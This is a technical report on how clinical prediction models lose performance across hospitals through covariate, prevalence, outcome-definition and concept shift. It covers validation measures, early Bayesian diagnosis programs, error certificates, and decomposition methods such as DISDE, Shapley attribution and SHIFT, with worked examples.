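# Clinical validation failures classified as covariate, label, prevalence or concept shift

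## Clinical prediction models, types of shift and what a guarantee states

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a patient, called features, into a risk of some outcome. The features might be an age, a set of blood results or the pixels of a chest X-ray. The outcome is a recorded result such as sepsis, a hip fracture or death in hospital. Some models are short scores that a doctor adds up on paper and others are neural networks, but both kinds are meant to help decide whom to test, admit and treat first.

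A model built on one hospital's patients often performs worse at another hospital, or at the same hospital years later. The usual reason is dataset shift, the machine-learning term for new data following a different distribution from the data used to develop the model. The new hospital may treat older patients, see the disease less often, or define a case differently, or the same blood result may indicate a different risk there. These changes reduce a model's performance in different ways, and they differ in whether anyone could have put a limit on the loss before the model went into use.

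### Validation and its measures

Developers build and test a model on development data. Hospitals then apply it to deployment data, which come from the place or time of use. Validation takes place between these two stages and can be internal or external. In internal validation, developers check the model on patients from the same population as the development data. They may hold back a random part of the records, rotate the held-back part so that every patient is a test case once (cross-validation), or redraw patients at random with replacement (bootstrapping). External validation uses a new set of patients. It is temporal if they come from the same place at another time, and geographic if they come from another place.

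*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines internal validation as a check for overfitting and external validation as a check of whether performance carries over to other settings. It argues that no prediction model can be called validated, because patient populations and measurement procedures differ between settings and change over time. Even a model that has performed well in tens of locations is not guaranteed to perform well in the next one.

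The most familiar measure of performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which many clinical papers call the "c-statistic". It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In an external validation of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the new data. Part of that fall occurred because the new data came from clinical trials, whose patients tend to resemble one another, and similar patients are harder to rank even when every predicted risk is right.

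Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. If a sepsis alarm goes off for 100 patients and 15 of them have sepsis, its PPV is 15%. PPV is probably the number that matters most to a nurse answering the alarms, and it depends heavily on how common sepsis is on the ward.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, about 40% should have the outcome. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) points out that AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every predicted risk from a well-calibrated model leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a doctor who orders a biopsy at a predicted risk of 10% would then miss every patient whose true risk is between 10% and 20%.

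Van Calster and colleagues also describe a model for death in hospital from Covid-19 whose calibration varied widely between cohorts. Validation in 24 cohorts from 16 countries gave a pooled AUROC of 0.77 and a pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths of 0.65, meaning 65 deaths for every 100 predicted. For a new cohort, the 95% prediction interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUROC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio, so a hospital adopting the model could not have known whether to expect about a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many.

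### Four types of shift

Write X for the features, Y for the outcome and P(X, Y) for their joint distribution, which gives how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Any joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) describes the mix of patients. P(Y|X) is the risk of the outcome for patients with given features, which the model tries to estimate. P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(X|Y) describes the features of patients with the outcome and of patients without it. The joint distribution can always be written as either P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y). The choice matters when the distribution changes, because the question is then which factor stayed the same.

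Covariate shift means that P(X) differs between development and deployment data while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the new hospital may have more patients over eighty, but an eighty-year-old with given blood results has the same risk in both settings. Prevalence shift means that P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, the disease may be rarer at the new hospital, but the patients who have it have the same mix of ages and blood results as in the development data.

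Outcome-definition shift is a change in the rule that decides which patients count as having the outcome. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore record different outcomes. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, mention the sepsis model of the records vendor Epic, whose performance dropped at least partly for this reason. Outcome-definition shift usually changes P(Y|X). Concept shift also changes P(Y|X), but the definition of the outcome stays the same, as when a new treatment makes a once deadly finding harmless.

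Prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X), even when P(X|Y) stays the same, so the types of shift are not fully separate. Suppose a finding occurs in 80% of patients with a disease and in 10% of patients without it. If the disease affects 20% of patients, someone with the finding has the disease with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If it affects 5%, the probability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or 30%. The two prevalences fully determine this change, so it makes sense to keep "concept shift" for changes in P(Y|X) that a new prevalence cannot explain.

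Covariate shift can also be mistaken for prevalence shift, since it usually changes how common the outcome is. If 2% of patients under 65 die and 10% of older patients do, raising the share of older patients from 30% to 60% raises mortality from 4.4% to 6.8%, even though the risk in each age group stays the same. A different death rate at a new hospital is therefore not, by itself, evidence of prevalence shift.

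Which split to reason from depends on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) reserves the term covariate shift for the first case and prevalence shift for the second. Diagnosis usually belongs to the second, since disease produces symptoms. For images, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) suggests asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would stay the same, but a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", reached by looking at the picture, would change. Two sets of labels for the same moles can therefore call for different splits. Health records mix causes such as age with effects such as fever, so for models built on them the type of shift is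 often a matter of judgement.

### Where the names come from

The vocabulary is fairly young. "Covariate shift" dates from about 2000, and "dataset shift" from *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009), a book edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others. Its opening chapter, by Amos Storkey, catalogued the common types by their causes. When Moreno-Torres and colleagues reviewed the field three years later they found a muddle. One published definition of covariate shift, by Cieslak and Chawla, required P(Y|X) to change, which is the opposite of the usual condition. (Chawla is also an author of the review.)

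The review's formal definitions are close to the ones above, except that they require concept shift to leave P(X) unchanged. The review set aside cases where both factors change, describing them as rare and, in 2012, impossible to solve. Because several things often change at once in hospitals, Wan and colleagues drop the extra conditions and count any change in P(X) as covariate shift, whether or not P(Y|X) also changes. This is realistic, but it drops the condition that makes the definition useful, since a guarantee under covariate shift depends on P(Y|X) staying the same.

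The most confusing conflict in terminology is over "label shift". In machine-learning papers, "label" means Y, and label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not, which is prevalence shift. A clinician could easily take the phrase to mean that somebody changed the labelling, which is a different event with a different remedy. The "label" shift in this report's title is a change in the rule for recording outcomes, and the report calls it outcome-definition shift throughout.

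Castro and colleagues renamed the types of shift for medical imaging after what happens in a clinic: population shift, prevalence shift, annotation shift (a changed labelling rule), manifestation shift (the disease shows itself differently in the body) and acquisition shift (a different scanner or protocol). They roughly equate annotation shift with what machine-learning papers call concept shift, so that name can cover both a changed definition and a changed disease. Data on X and Y alone are not enough to tell the two apart, so one has to find out how each hospital recorded the outcome.

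| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of patients | P(Y given X) | population shift, population drift |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y), how common the outcome is | P(X given Y) | label shift, target shift, prior probability shift |
| Outcome-definition shift | the rule for recording Y | the patients and their illness | annotation shift, sometimes concept shift |
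| Concept shift | P(Y given X), beyond the effect of a new prevalence | the rule for recording Y | concept drift, conditional shift, manifestation shift |

Sources disagree on how to classify differences between scanners. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists them under covariate shift, with P(Y|X) unchanged. Castro and colleagues give them a separate category, with good reason. If a new machine produces brighter images, a given brightness now corresponds to different tissue, so P(Y|X) has changed for that image even though the patients are the same. The classification matters in practice. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method for distinguishing prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two, on the grounds that corrections for a new scanner fail when the frequency of disease has changed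 instead.

### Early failures, 1961 to 1981

The difficulty is much older than the names. In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, described a computer program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. For each of 33 conditions, one of them "normal", the program multiplied the incidence of the condition by the probability of each of the patient's symptoms in it, and scaled the results to add up to one:

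P(disease | symptoms) ∝ P(disease) × P(symptom 1 | disease) × P(symptom 2 | disease) × …

The probabilities came from published data, from 1,035 patients referred to the group's laboratory and, for rare defects, from reasoning about physiology. Warner and colleagues wrote that incidence and age might vary between populations, but that the probability of each other symptom in each disease "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next". This is the assumption behind prevalence shift, that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, and they stated it almost fifty years before the book.

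Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964), in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, reported accuracy equal to that of an experienced specialist. But Lasko and colleagues recount that the group's 1961 model failed on external data. In 1966, Bruce and Yarnall found a similar failure using data from three sites and attributed it to differences in the conditional probabilities, which Warner had expected to hold.

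Many more programs followed. In *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979) reviewed 58 empirically tested programs, 60% of which were based on Bayes' theorem. The accuracy of the Bayesian programs ranged from 57% to 100%. This range is poor evidence of shift because the programs addressed different diseases, which the reviewers thought was probably the main cause of the variation.

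According to Lasko and colleagues, Alvan Feinstein argued in 1973 that probabilistic diagnosis was fatally flawed because the accuracy of observation, the prevalence of disease and even the definitions of the recorded findings varied from site to site. In *An Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning III. The Construction of Clinical Algorithms*, Feinstein (1974) wrote of "two insurmountable handicaps" in a purely statistical approach and traced them to its neglect of the intermediate decisions between a finding and a diagnosis.

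*Geographical Variation in Disease Presentation* (de Dombal, Staniland and Clamp, 1981) appeared in the first issue of the journal *Medical Decision Making*. By then, large surveys had shown that both the prevalence and the presentation of disease varied dramatically with location. According to Lasko and colleagues, de Dombal doubted that anyone could design a diagnosis engine on one site's data that worked at others. But he reported that probabilities pooled from all the sites performed much better at each site than probabilities from another site, though not quite as well as the site's own.

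### What a held-out certificate states

A certificate is a statement, computed from data, that a model's error lies below a stated limit with a stated probability, given stated assumptions. The simplest kind needs only a finished model and a set of held-out patients, meaning patients whose records played no part in building it. One counts the share of them that the model gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, then limits how far that share is likely to fall below the true error rate. For n patients, the chance that it falls short by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Set this chance equal to δ and solve for t, and it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

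true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

If a model errs on 8% of 10,000 held-out patients and we want 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), then ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, the square root of 3.0/20,000 is about 0.012, and the true error is at most about 9.2%. For a plain count of errors, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound of about 8.5%. The same formula works for PPV if we count only the flagged patients, but with 500 flagged among the 10,000, the margin grows from 1.2 to 5.5 percentage points.

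The bound applies regardless of how the model works or what the disease is, but it requires that the developers fixed the model before they looked at the 10,000 patients, and that those patients are independent draws from a single distribution. "True error" means the error rate in that distribution only.

Suppose a model errs on 35% of patients over eighty and 5% of everyone else, and that 10% of the held-out patients are over eighty. Its average error there is 8%. At a second hospital, where half the patients are over eighty, the same model has an error of 20%, even though its error rate within each group is unchanged. The certificate is still true because it applies only to the first hospital. With a million held-out patients from the first hospital, the certified limit would tighten to 8.1%, but the error at the second would still be 20%.

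Castro and colleagues note that performance after deployment can be arbitrarily poor if the two distributions can differ without restriction. A guarantee for a new hospital therefore needs a further assumption, either about what stays the same or, in bounds that allow for shift, about how much the distribution can change. Hospitals also struggle to detect a wrong assumption after deployment, because the new data arrive without confirmed outcomes.

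Chance alone accounts for some disappointing validations. A model with a true error rate of 8% can easily show anything from 4% to 12% when tested on 200 patients. Wan and colleagues trained models on 10,000 simulated patients and tested each on 1,000 new datasets from the same source. The errors formed a bell curve even though there was no shift. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group.

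### Overfitting and information leaks

Overfitting can look just like shift. An overfitted model relies partly on patterns that occur in the training data only by chance, so it performs worse on any new patients, even those from the same hospital in the same month. Shift does not reduce performance on new patients from that original source, so testing on them can distinguish the two. Lasko and colleagues think that a noticeable share of reported failures is unrecognised overfitting, but they knew of no experiment that had measured how much of the failure comes from developers' errors and how much from real differences between sites.

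A held-out certificate is valid even for an overfitted model, provided that the held-out patients are not used to develop it. Developers often try a model on the test set, adjust it and try again, which makes the reported performance unrealistic. Castro and colleagues call this a major problem for regulators. If a team picks the best of 100 finished models on the same 10,000 patients, it has to divide δ by 100, which raises the limit for an observed error of 8% from 9.2% to just under 10%. That correction may be too small when each new model depends on how the last one scored.

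An information leak occurs when the development data contain something that the model will not have at the bedside. Lasko and colleagues describe a common one in sepsis prediction, in which developers take each positive case from admission to the onset of sepsis and each negative case from admission to discharge. Time since admission, or an event such as weaning from a ventilator, then reveals the outcome, because only the negative cases run to the end of the stay. Such a leak is worse than overfitting in one respect, because another hospital that assembles its records in the same way will reproduce it, so the model can pass an external validation and fail only in live use.

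Leaks also occur between training and test sets. In the well-known case of CheXNet, a neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, the developers first split their data by image rather than by patient, so images of the same person could appear in both sets. An error rate from such a split applies to new images of patients in the training set, and Hoeffding's inequality cannot extend it to new patients. The developers corrected the split, but CheXNet still failed to generalize to other sites.

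## How a drop in performance is divided among types of shift

When a model's error rises at a new hospital for reasons other than overfitting, several types of shift have usually occurred together. For example, the patients may be older, and the model may also do worse on patients of any given age. The right repair depends on how much each change contributes. If the mix of patients accounts for most of the increase in error, the developers may be able to retrain on the data they already have, giving older patients more weight. If P(Y|X) has changed, they usually need new outcome data from the new hospital.

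The methods can be compared using a made-up example in which age group is the model's only feature. In the development data, 80% of patients are younger, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% are older, with an error rate of 20%, so the average error rate is 8%. At the new hospital, half the patients are older, and the error rate is 8% for younger patients and 26% for older ones, so the average is 17%. The task is to divide the increase of 9 percentage points between the new age mix and the higher error within each age group. Because the model gives everyone in an age group the same risk, a higher error within a group can only come from a change in P(Y|X).

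### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest method changes P(X) and P(Y|X) one after the other and works out the error in between. Write p₀(x) for the share of development patients with features x and e₀(x) for the model's error rate among them, and p₁(x) and e₁(x) for the same quantities at the new hospital. The standard two-term split, as given by Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, is then

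change in error = Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] e₀(x) + Σ p₁(x) [e₁(x) − e₀(x)]

The left-hand sum is the covariate part, which measures the effect of the new patient mix at the old error rates. The right-hand sum is the outcome part, which measures the effect of the new error rates once the mix has changed. In the example, the new mix with the old error rates would give an average error of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The change in mix therefore accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the increase (from 8% to 12.5%), and the change in P(Y|X) accounts for the other 4.5.

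Changing P(Y|X) first gives a different split for the same hospitals. The old mix with the new error rates has an average error of 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 26% = 11.6%, so P(Y|X) now accounts for 3.6 points and the mix for 5.4. The split shifts by 0.9 points because error rose by 6 points among older patients but only 3 among younger ones, and the share of older patients grew by 30 percentage points. Together these changes add 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points, which count towards whichever factor changes last.

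Each method calculates the part due to P(Y|X) as a weighted average of those two increases, 3 and 6 points. The methods differ in how much weight they give to older patients, and the right weight can't be determined from data.

### Comparing only patients found at both hospitals

Changing the mix first requires e₀(x) for every kind of patient at the new hospital. If the new hospital treats children and the development data contain none, no such number exists. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get round this by comparing P(Y|X) only on patients of kinds that both datasets contain. Their method, called DISDE (for "distribution shift decomposition"), constructs an artificial population, the shared distribution, in which a kind of patient has the share

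s(x) ∝ p₀(x) p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x))

A kind of patient that is rare in either dataset is rare in the shared distribution too, and one that is missing from either is missing there. The change in error then has three terms:

change in error = Σ [s(x) − p₀(x)] e₀(x) + Σ s(x) [e₁(x) − e₀(x)] + Σ [p₁(x) − s(x)] e₁(x)

The middle term is the effect of the change in P(Y|X), measured on the shared population. The outer terms are both effects of the patient mix, but they suggest different fixes. The left-hand term is large when the new hospital has more of the difficult patients already in the development data, in which case retraining with different weights may be enough. The right-hand term is large when the model does badly on patients who were rare or absent in development, and fixing that requires collecting data on them.

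In the example, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5/1.3 = 0.31 for younger patients and 0.2 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.14 for older ones. Scaled to add up to one, the shares are 68% and 32%. The average error in this shared population is 9.8% at the old error rates and 13.7% at the new ones. DISDE therefore attributes about 1.8 points to the move from the development mix to the shared mix, 4.0 to P(Y|X) and 3.3 to the move from the shared mix to the new hospital's mix. (The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 9.)

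Nobody can tabulate the shares like this with dozens of features, so Cai and colleagues train a second model, a classifier, to predict each patient's hospital from the features. They then weight each development patient in proportion to the predicted probability of coming from the new hospital, and each new patient in proportion to the predicted probability of coming from the development data. Patients whom the classifier confidently places in their own dataset therefore get little weight. The method needs recorded outcomes from both hospitals, but fewer from the new one than training a new model would require.

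Cai and colleagues list alternative formulas for the shared distribution. Taking the smaller of the two shares for each kind of patient, min(p₀, p₁), changes the P(Y|X) part in the example only slightly, to 3.9 points. A strict cut-off can change the result more. If the shared population includes only kinds of patient whose shares at the two hospitals differ by less than a factor of two, the older patients (20% against 50%) are excluded, and the P(Y|X) part falls to 3 points. Cai and colleagues decided against a cut-off because its level would be arbitrary, and they report that in practice their conclusions were not very sensitive to the formula.

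They tested DISDE on US census records, where they could create shifts of a known kind. A model that predicted employment without using education as a feature was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and for 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the loss to P(Y|X), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two terms for changes in the mix of people. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, the term for rare or unseen people accounted for 17.2 points of the loss and the other two for almost nothing. When they instead trained on data that included everyone but over-represented young people, the term for difficult but familiar people rose to 2.0 points, and reweighting the existing data raised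 accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on satellite images, comparing an ordinary neural network with one trained so that its internal features were similar for old and new images. Both networks lost about 7 points of accuracy on the new images. DISDE attributed almost all of the ordinary network's loss to a change in the distribution of its internal features, but it attributed 5.3 points of the other network's loss to a change in the relation between features and outcome. Both networks were tested on the same images and labels, so the type of shift depended on the features used to describe the images. An attribution for a chest X-ray model may likewise depend on whether the features are the network's summary of the image or recorded facts such as age, sex and scanner.

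### Averaging over all the orders

One can also average each factor's contribution over the possible orders, which avoids choosing an order or a shared population. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the joint winnings of several players according to what each contributes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) treats the factors of the joint distribution as the players. The value of a set of factors is the change in the model's error when those factors take their new form and the rest keep their old one. A factor's attribution is the change in this value from adding the factor, averaged over all the orders in which the factors could be added. With two factors there are two orders, so in the example the mix gets (4.5 + 5.4)/2 = 4.95 points and P(Y|X) gets (4.5 + 3.6)/2 = 4.05.

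| Method | Weight on older patients when measuring P(Y given X) | Points due to patient mix | Points due to P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-term split, mix changed first | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two-term split, mix changed last | 20% | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Shapley value | 35% | 4.95 | 4.05 |
| DISDE | 32% | 1.8 + 3.3 | 4.0 |

The Shapley method is most useful when there are more than two factors. Suppose age affects blood pressure and both affect the risk of death. The joint distribution then splits into P(age), P(blood pressure | age) and P(death | age, blood pressure), and each factor gets its own attribution. The two-term split would count a change in either of the first two as covariate shift, so it would not distinguish an older population from a new way of treating blood pressure.

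Because nobody has data from a hospital where only some of the factors have changed, Zhang and colleagues estimate the error for each combination of changed factors by weighting the development patients. Three factors have 8 combinations and ten have 1,024, so the method relies on approximations when there are many factors. The attributions always add up to the total change, a factor that has not changed gets zero, and swapping the two hospitals only reverses the signs. An attribution can be negative because some shifts reduce a model's error, which offsets part of the increase caused by others.

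The finer division requires stronger assumptions. Someone must supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and the data must include every variable in it. The factors must be able to change independently, and every kind of patient at the new hospital must also appear in the development data. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to intensive-care records and tumour slides, and also tested it with incorrect graphs. The attributions still summed to the total drop in performance, but they were spread over more factors than had changed.

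### Changes in AUROC and calibration

DISDE and the Shapley method divide up changes in measures that are averages over patients, such as the error rate or the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome). The formulas above do not apply directly to AUROC, because it compares pairs of patients. Most clinical validations nevertheless report AUROC, and medical statisticians had developed their own way of interpreting changes in it some years earlier.

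Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, recommend comparing the patients before looking at the model's performance. They do this in two ways. The first is a "membership model", a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient belongs to the development or the validation sample. It serves almost the same purpose as the classifier in DISDE. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the samples are nearly indistinguishable and the validation tests only whether the result can be reproduced. If the AUROC is higher, the validation tests whether the model works on different kinds of patients. The second is to compare the mean and spread of the model's linear predictor, the weighted sum of features that the model converts into a risk. A wider spread means more varied patients, who are easier to rank. They then measure the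 model's calibration and AUROC in the validation sample, and finally interpret these results together with the comparison of patients.

In the two-age example, a membership model based on age group would have an AUROC of 0.65, enough to show that the patients differ, but it would not divide the 9 points among types of shift. Debray and colleagues also include the outcome among the model's variables, so a change in P(Y|X) alone could raise the AUROC, which therefore does not measure only covariate shift. The approach is still in use. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*, for instance, describes a membership model built from the outcomes, gender and all the predictors.

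Debray and colleagues applied the framework to a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. They developed the model on 1,295 primary-care patients, using seven patient characteristics and a blood test called D-dimer, and validated it in three other samples. The calibration intercept in the table is the difference between observed and predicted risks on the log-odds scale. It is zero when the average prediction is right and negative when predictions are too high.

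| Sample | Patients with thrombosis | AUROC of membership model | Calibration intercept | AUROC of diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 22% | n/a | 0 | 0.79 |
| Validation 1, primary care | 16% | 0.56 | −0.52 | 0.76 |
| Validation 2, primary care | 13% | 0.71 | −0.05 | 0.82 |
| Validation 3, secondary care | 23% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Thrombosis was less common in validations 1 and 2 than in the development data, but for different reasons. Patients in validation 2 had fewer abnormal D-dimer results and fewer swollen calves, and the model predicted the lower frequency almost exactly, which is consistent with covariate shift. In validation 1 the patients resembled those in the development data, but fewer of them had a clot than the model predicted. Validation 3 had about as many cases as the development data, but its patients looked less ill on the recorded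 features, so the predicted risks were too low. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacked important predictors there.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) proposes a rule that helps in reading such a table. Calibration depends on P(Y|X), so a model that is perfectly calibrated for every kind of patient remains so under covariate shift, while its AUROC usually changes. AUROC depends on P(X|Y), so it stays the same under prevalence shift, while calibration changes. If neither changes, the two settings were probably too similar to test how the model performs under a shift.

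Validation 2 fits the pattern of covariate shift, and validation 1 comes close to that of prevalence shift. In validation 1, AUROC fell by 0.03, which is not much more than sampling error. If thrombosis fell from 22% to 16% of patients while P(X|Y) stayed the same, every patient's log-odds of thrombosis would fall by 0.39. The observed fall was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.11. In validation 3 both measures changed, so neither covariate shift nor prevalence shift is a sufficient explanation alone.

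The rule associates covariate shift with prognosis, where the features are mostly causes of the outcome, and prevalence shift with diagnosis, where they are mostly effects. The thrombosis model is diagnostic, yet validation 2 resembled the prognostic case, possibly because the model's features include causes, such as recent surgery, as well as effects, such as a swollen calf. Van Amsterdam tested the rule on 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As expected, the relative change in AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with about eight times the variance. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data did not include calibration, so half of the rule remained untested.

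In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) estimate the two-term split for a change in AUROC, with the patient mix changed first. They calculate the model's predicted risk for each new patient and draw artificial outcomes at random from those risks. The AUROC on these outcomes is a benchmark, the value the model would reach in the new population if its predicted risks were correct. The difference between the development AUROC and the benchmark is the effect of the patient mix. The difference between the benchmark and the observed AUROC is the effect of wrong coefficients, which means that P(Y|X) in the new population differs from the model's.

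In one simulation, the AUROC was 0.92 in both development and validation, although the patients had become more varied and the predictor had lost a third of its effect. The more varied patients alone would have raised the AUROC to the benchmark of 0.96, but the weaker predictor brought it back down. In another simulation, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 because the patients were more alike, although every coefficient was still correct. With real patients, a model for death after traumatic brain injury had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and 0.69 in another study, HIT II, where the benchmark was 0.77. The fall of 0.02 therefore combined a gain of 0.06 from the mix of patients with a loss of 0.08 from incorrect coefficients.

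De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues try to make the same separation in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*. They standardise the samples using propensity scores, which are estimated probabilities of belonging to one sample rather than another.

### Subgroups and single features

An average can hide a large loss in a small group. If overall accuracy falls from 85% to 83%, it may have dropped sharply for patients with one disease and improved slightly for everyone else. A change in the mix of patients may also harm different patients than a change in P(Y|X) does. Singh and colleagues therefore use a series of statistical tests, called SHIFT, instead of dividing up the average drop.

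The user first chooses a tolerance τ, the largest acceptable rise in error, and a minimum subgroup size. For the outcome part, the null hypothesis is that in every subgroup of at least that size, the average of e₁(x) − e₀(x) over the new patients is at most τ. For the covariate part, the null hypothesis is that the change in patient mix within each such subgroup, at the old error rates, raises the error by at most τ. Rejecting either hypothesis indicates that the corresponding shift raised the error by more than τ in at least one of these subgroups. Because it can't check every possible subgroup, the method uses part of the data to find the most suspicious one and the rest to test it.

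In the two-age example, the change in P(Y|X) lowers performance by 6 points for older patients and 3 points for younger ones. The new age mix lowers it by 4.5 points in the population as a whole but doesn't change it within either age group. With a tolerance of 5 points and enough data, SHIFT would find an outcome shift among older patients and no covariate shift. With a tolerance of 4 points, it would find both. Detecting a shift can require a lot of data. In simulations with 8,000 records from each source, half of them set aside for evaluation, SHIFT detected an outcome shift confined to one subgroup in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for the better of two standard tests.

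If a test finds a harmed subgroup, further tests look for the features responsible. For each feature or small set of features, Singh and colleagues construct a simpler shift in which only that feature or set changes directly, and test whether it accounts for the drop in performance in every subgroup to within the tolerance. SHIFT flags the feature or set if the test does not reject this explanation. Flags are weak evidence when samples are small, because the tests then reject few explanations and can leave many features flagged. Singh and colleagues expect a human expert to check the flagged features.

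They ran such a check themselves in a study of unplanned readmissions. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees and 27 features to predict whether a discharged patient would have to return. It was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. The two datasets had 7,468 and 6,515 records, and accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. SHIFT found subgroups with unacceptable losses from both covariate and outcome shift. The subgroup found by the covariate test included 41.8% of the safety-net patients, and accuracy for them fell by 15.4%.

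The top feature for both types of shift was the number of emergency department visits. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. The feature appeared under both types because a different way of counting changes both how often each number occurs, P(X), and what kind of patient a given number describes, P(Y|X). After they corrected the extraction, the covariate test no longer showed a significant loss in any subgroup.

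This failure resembles what Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift, with a database query in place of the scanner, and none of the four standard types describes it well. A two-term split would have divided the loss between patient mix and P(Y|X) and suggested reweighting or retraining, but the hospital only needed to count visits in the same way. The statistics narrowed the search to one of 27 features, but people found the cause only by examining the extraction procedure.

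### When the same loss fits two types of shift

All the splits so far start from P(X)P(Y|X). Starting from P(Y)P(X|Y) instead can make the same loss look like a different type of shift. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial worlds, each with one feature X and one continuous outcome Y. In one world X causes Y. X is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1, and Y equals X plus random noise, also with variance 1. In the other world Y causes X. Y has mean μ and variance 1, and X equals Y plus the same kind of noise. The model predicts Y as φX, where φ is a fixed number. If the mean μ moves from μ₁ to μ₂, the model's mean squared error changes in both worlds by

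(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

The same change in error comes from covariate shift if X causes Y, but from prevalence shift (or its counterpart for a continuous outcome) if Y causes X. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attributing the loss correctly requires knowing how the data arise.

If φ is ½ and the mean moves from 0 to 2, the error rises by exactly 1 whether X causes Y or Y causes X. When X causes Y, a split into P(X) and P(Y|X) correctly attributes the entire rise to P(X). When Y causes X, the same split wrongly attributes the entire rise to P(Y|X). The shift looks like pure concept shift because the average outcome at any given value of X has risen by 1 and the model's predictions have not. A split into P(Y) and P(X|Y) would attribute the entire rise to P(Y). DISDE can also perform that split, with Y taking the place of X in the formulas.

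With outcomes from both hospitals, data can distinguish these two worlds, because P(Y|X) stays fixed only in one and P(X|Y) only in the other. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, provide tests for this purpose. Their method, DetectShift, tests separately whether P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X), P(X|Y) and the joint distribution have changed. It measures each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The total then splits in two ways:

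total shift = shift in P(X) + shift in P(Y|X) = shift in P(Y) + shift in P(X|Y)

In the case where Y causes X and the mean moves from 0 to 2, the total shift is 2. It can be split into 1 for P(X) and 1 for P(Y|X), or into 2 for P(Y) and 0 for P(X|Y). The zero shows that the whole change can be described as a change in P(Y). These figures measure how far the distributions have moved, not how much the model's performance has dropped, and a small change in one factor can reduce performance more than a large change in another.

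Hospital data will seldom produce an exact zero like this. When the patients, the frequency of disease and the treatment all differ, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) both change. Both ways of dividing the total are then correct, and choosing between them requires knowing what causes what. The test for P(Y|X) also depends on a good estimate of that distribution, and Maia Polo and colleagues can guarantee the test's false-alarm rate only up to the error in the estimate.

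### Identifying the type without outcomes

The ambiguity is much worse until the new hospital has confirmed outcomes. Take again the world where Y causes X, and suppose that the hospital has only the features, whose mean has risen from 0 to 2. If P(Y) changed and P(X|Y) did not, the model's mean squared error has risen from 0.5 to 1.5. If P(X) changed and P(Y|X) did not, the error is still 0.5. Both explanations fit the features equally well, so no analysis of the features alone can show whether the error has risen.

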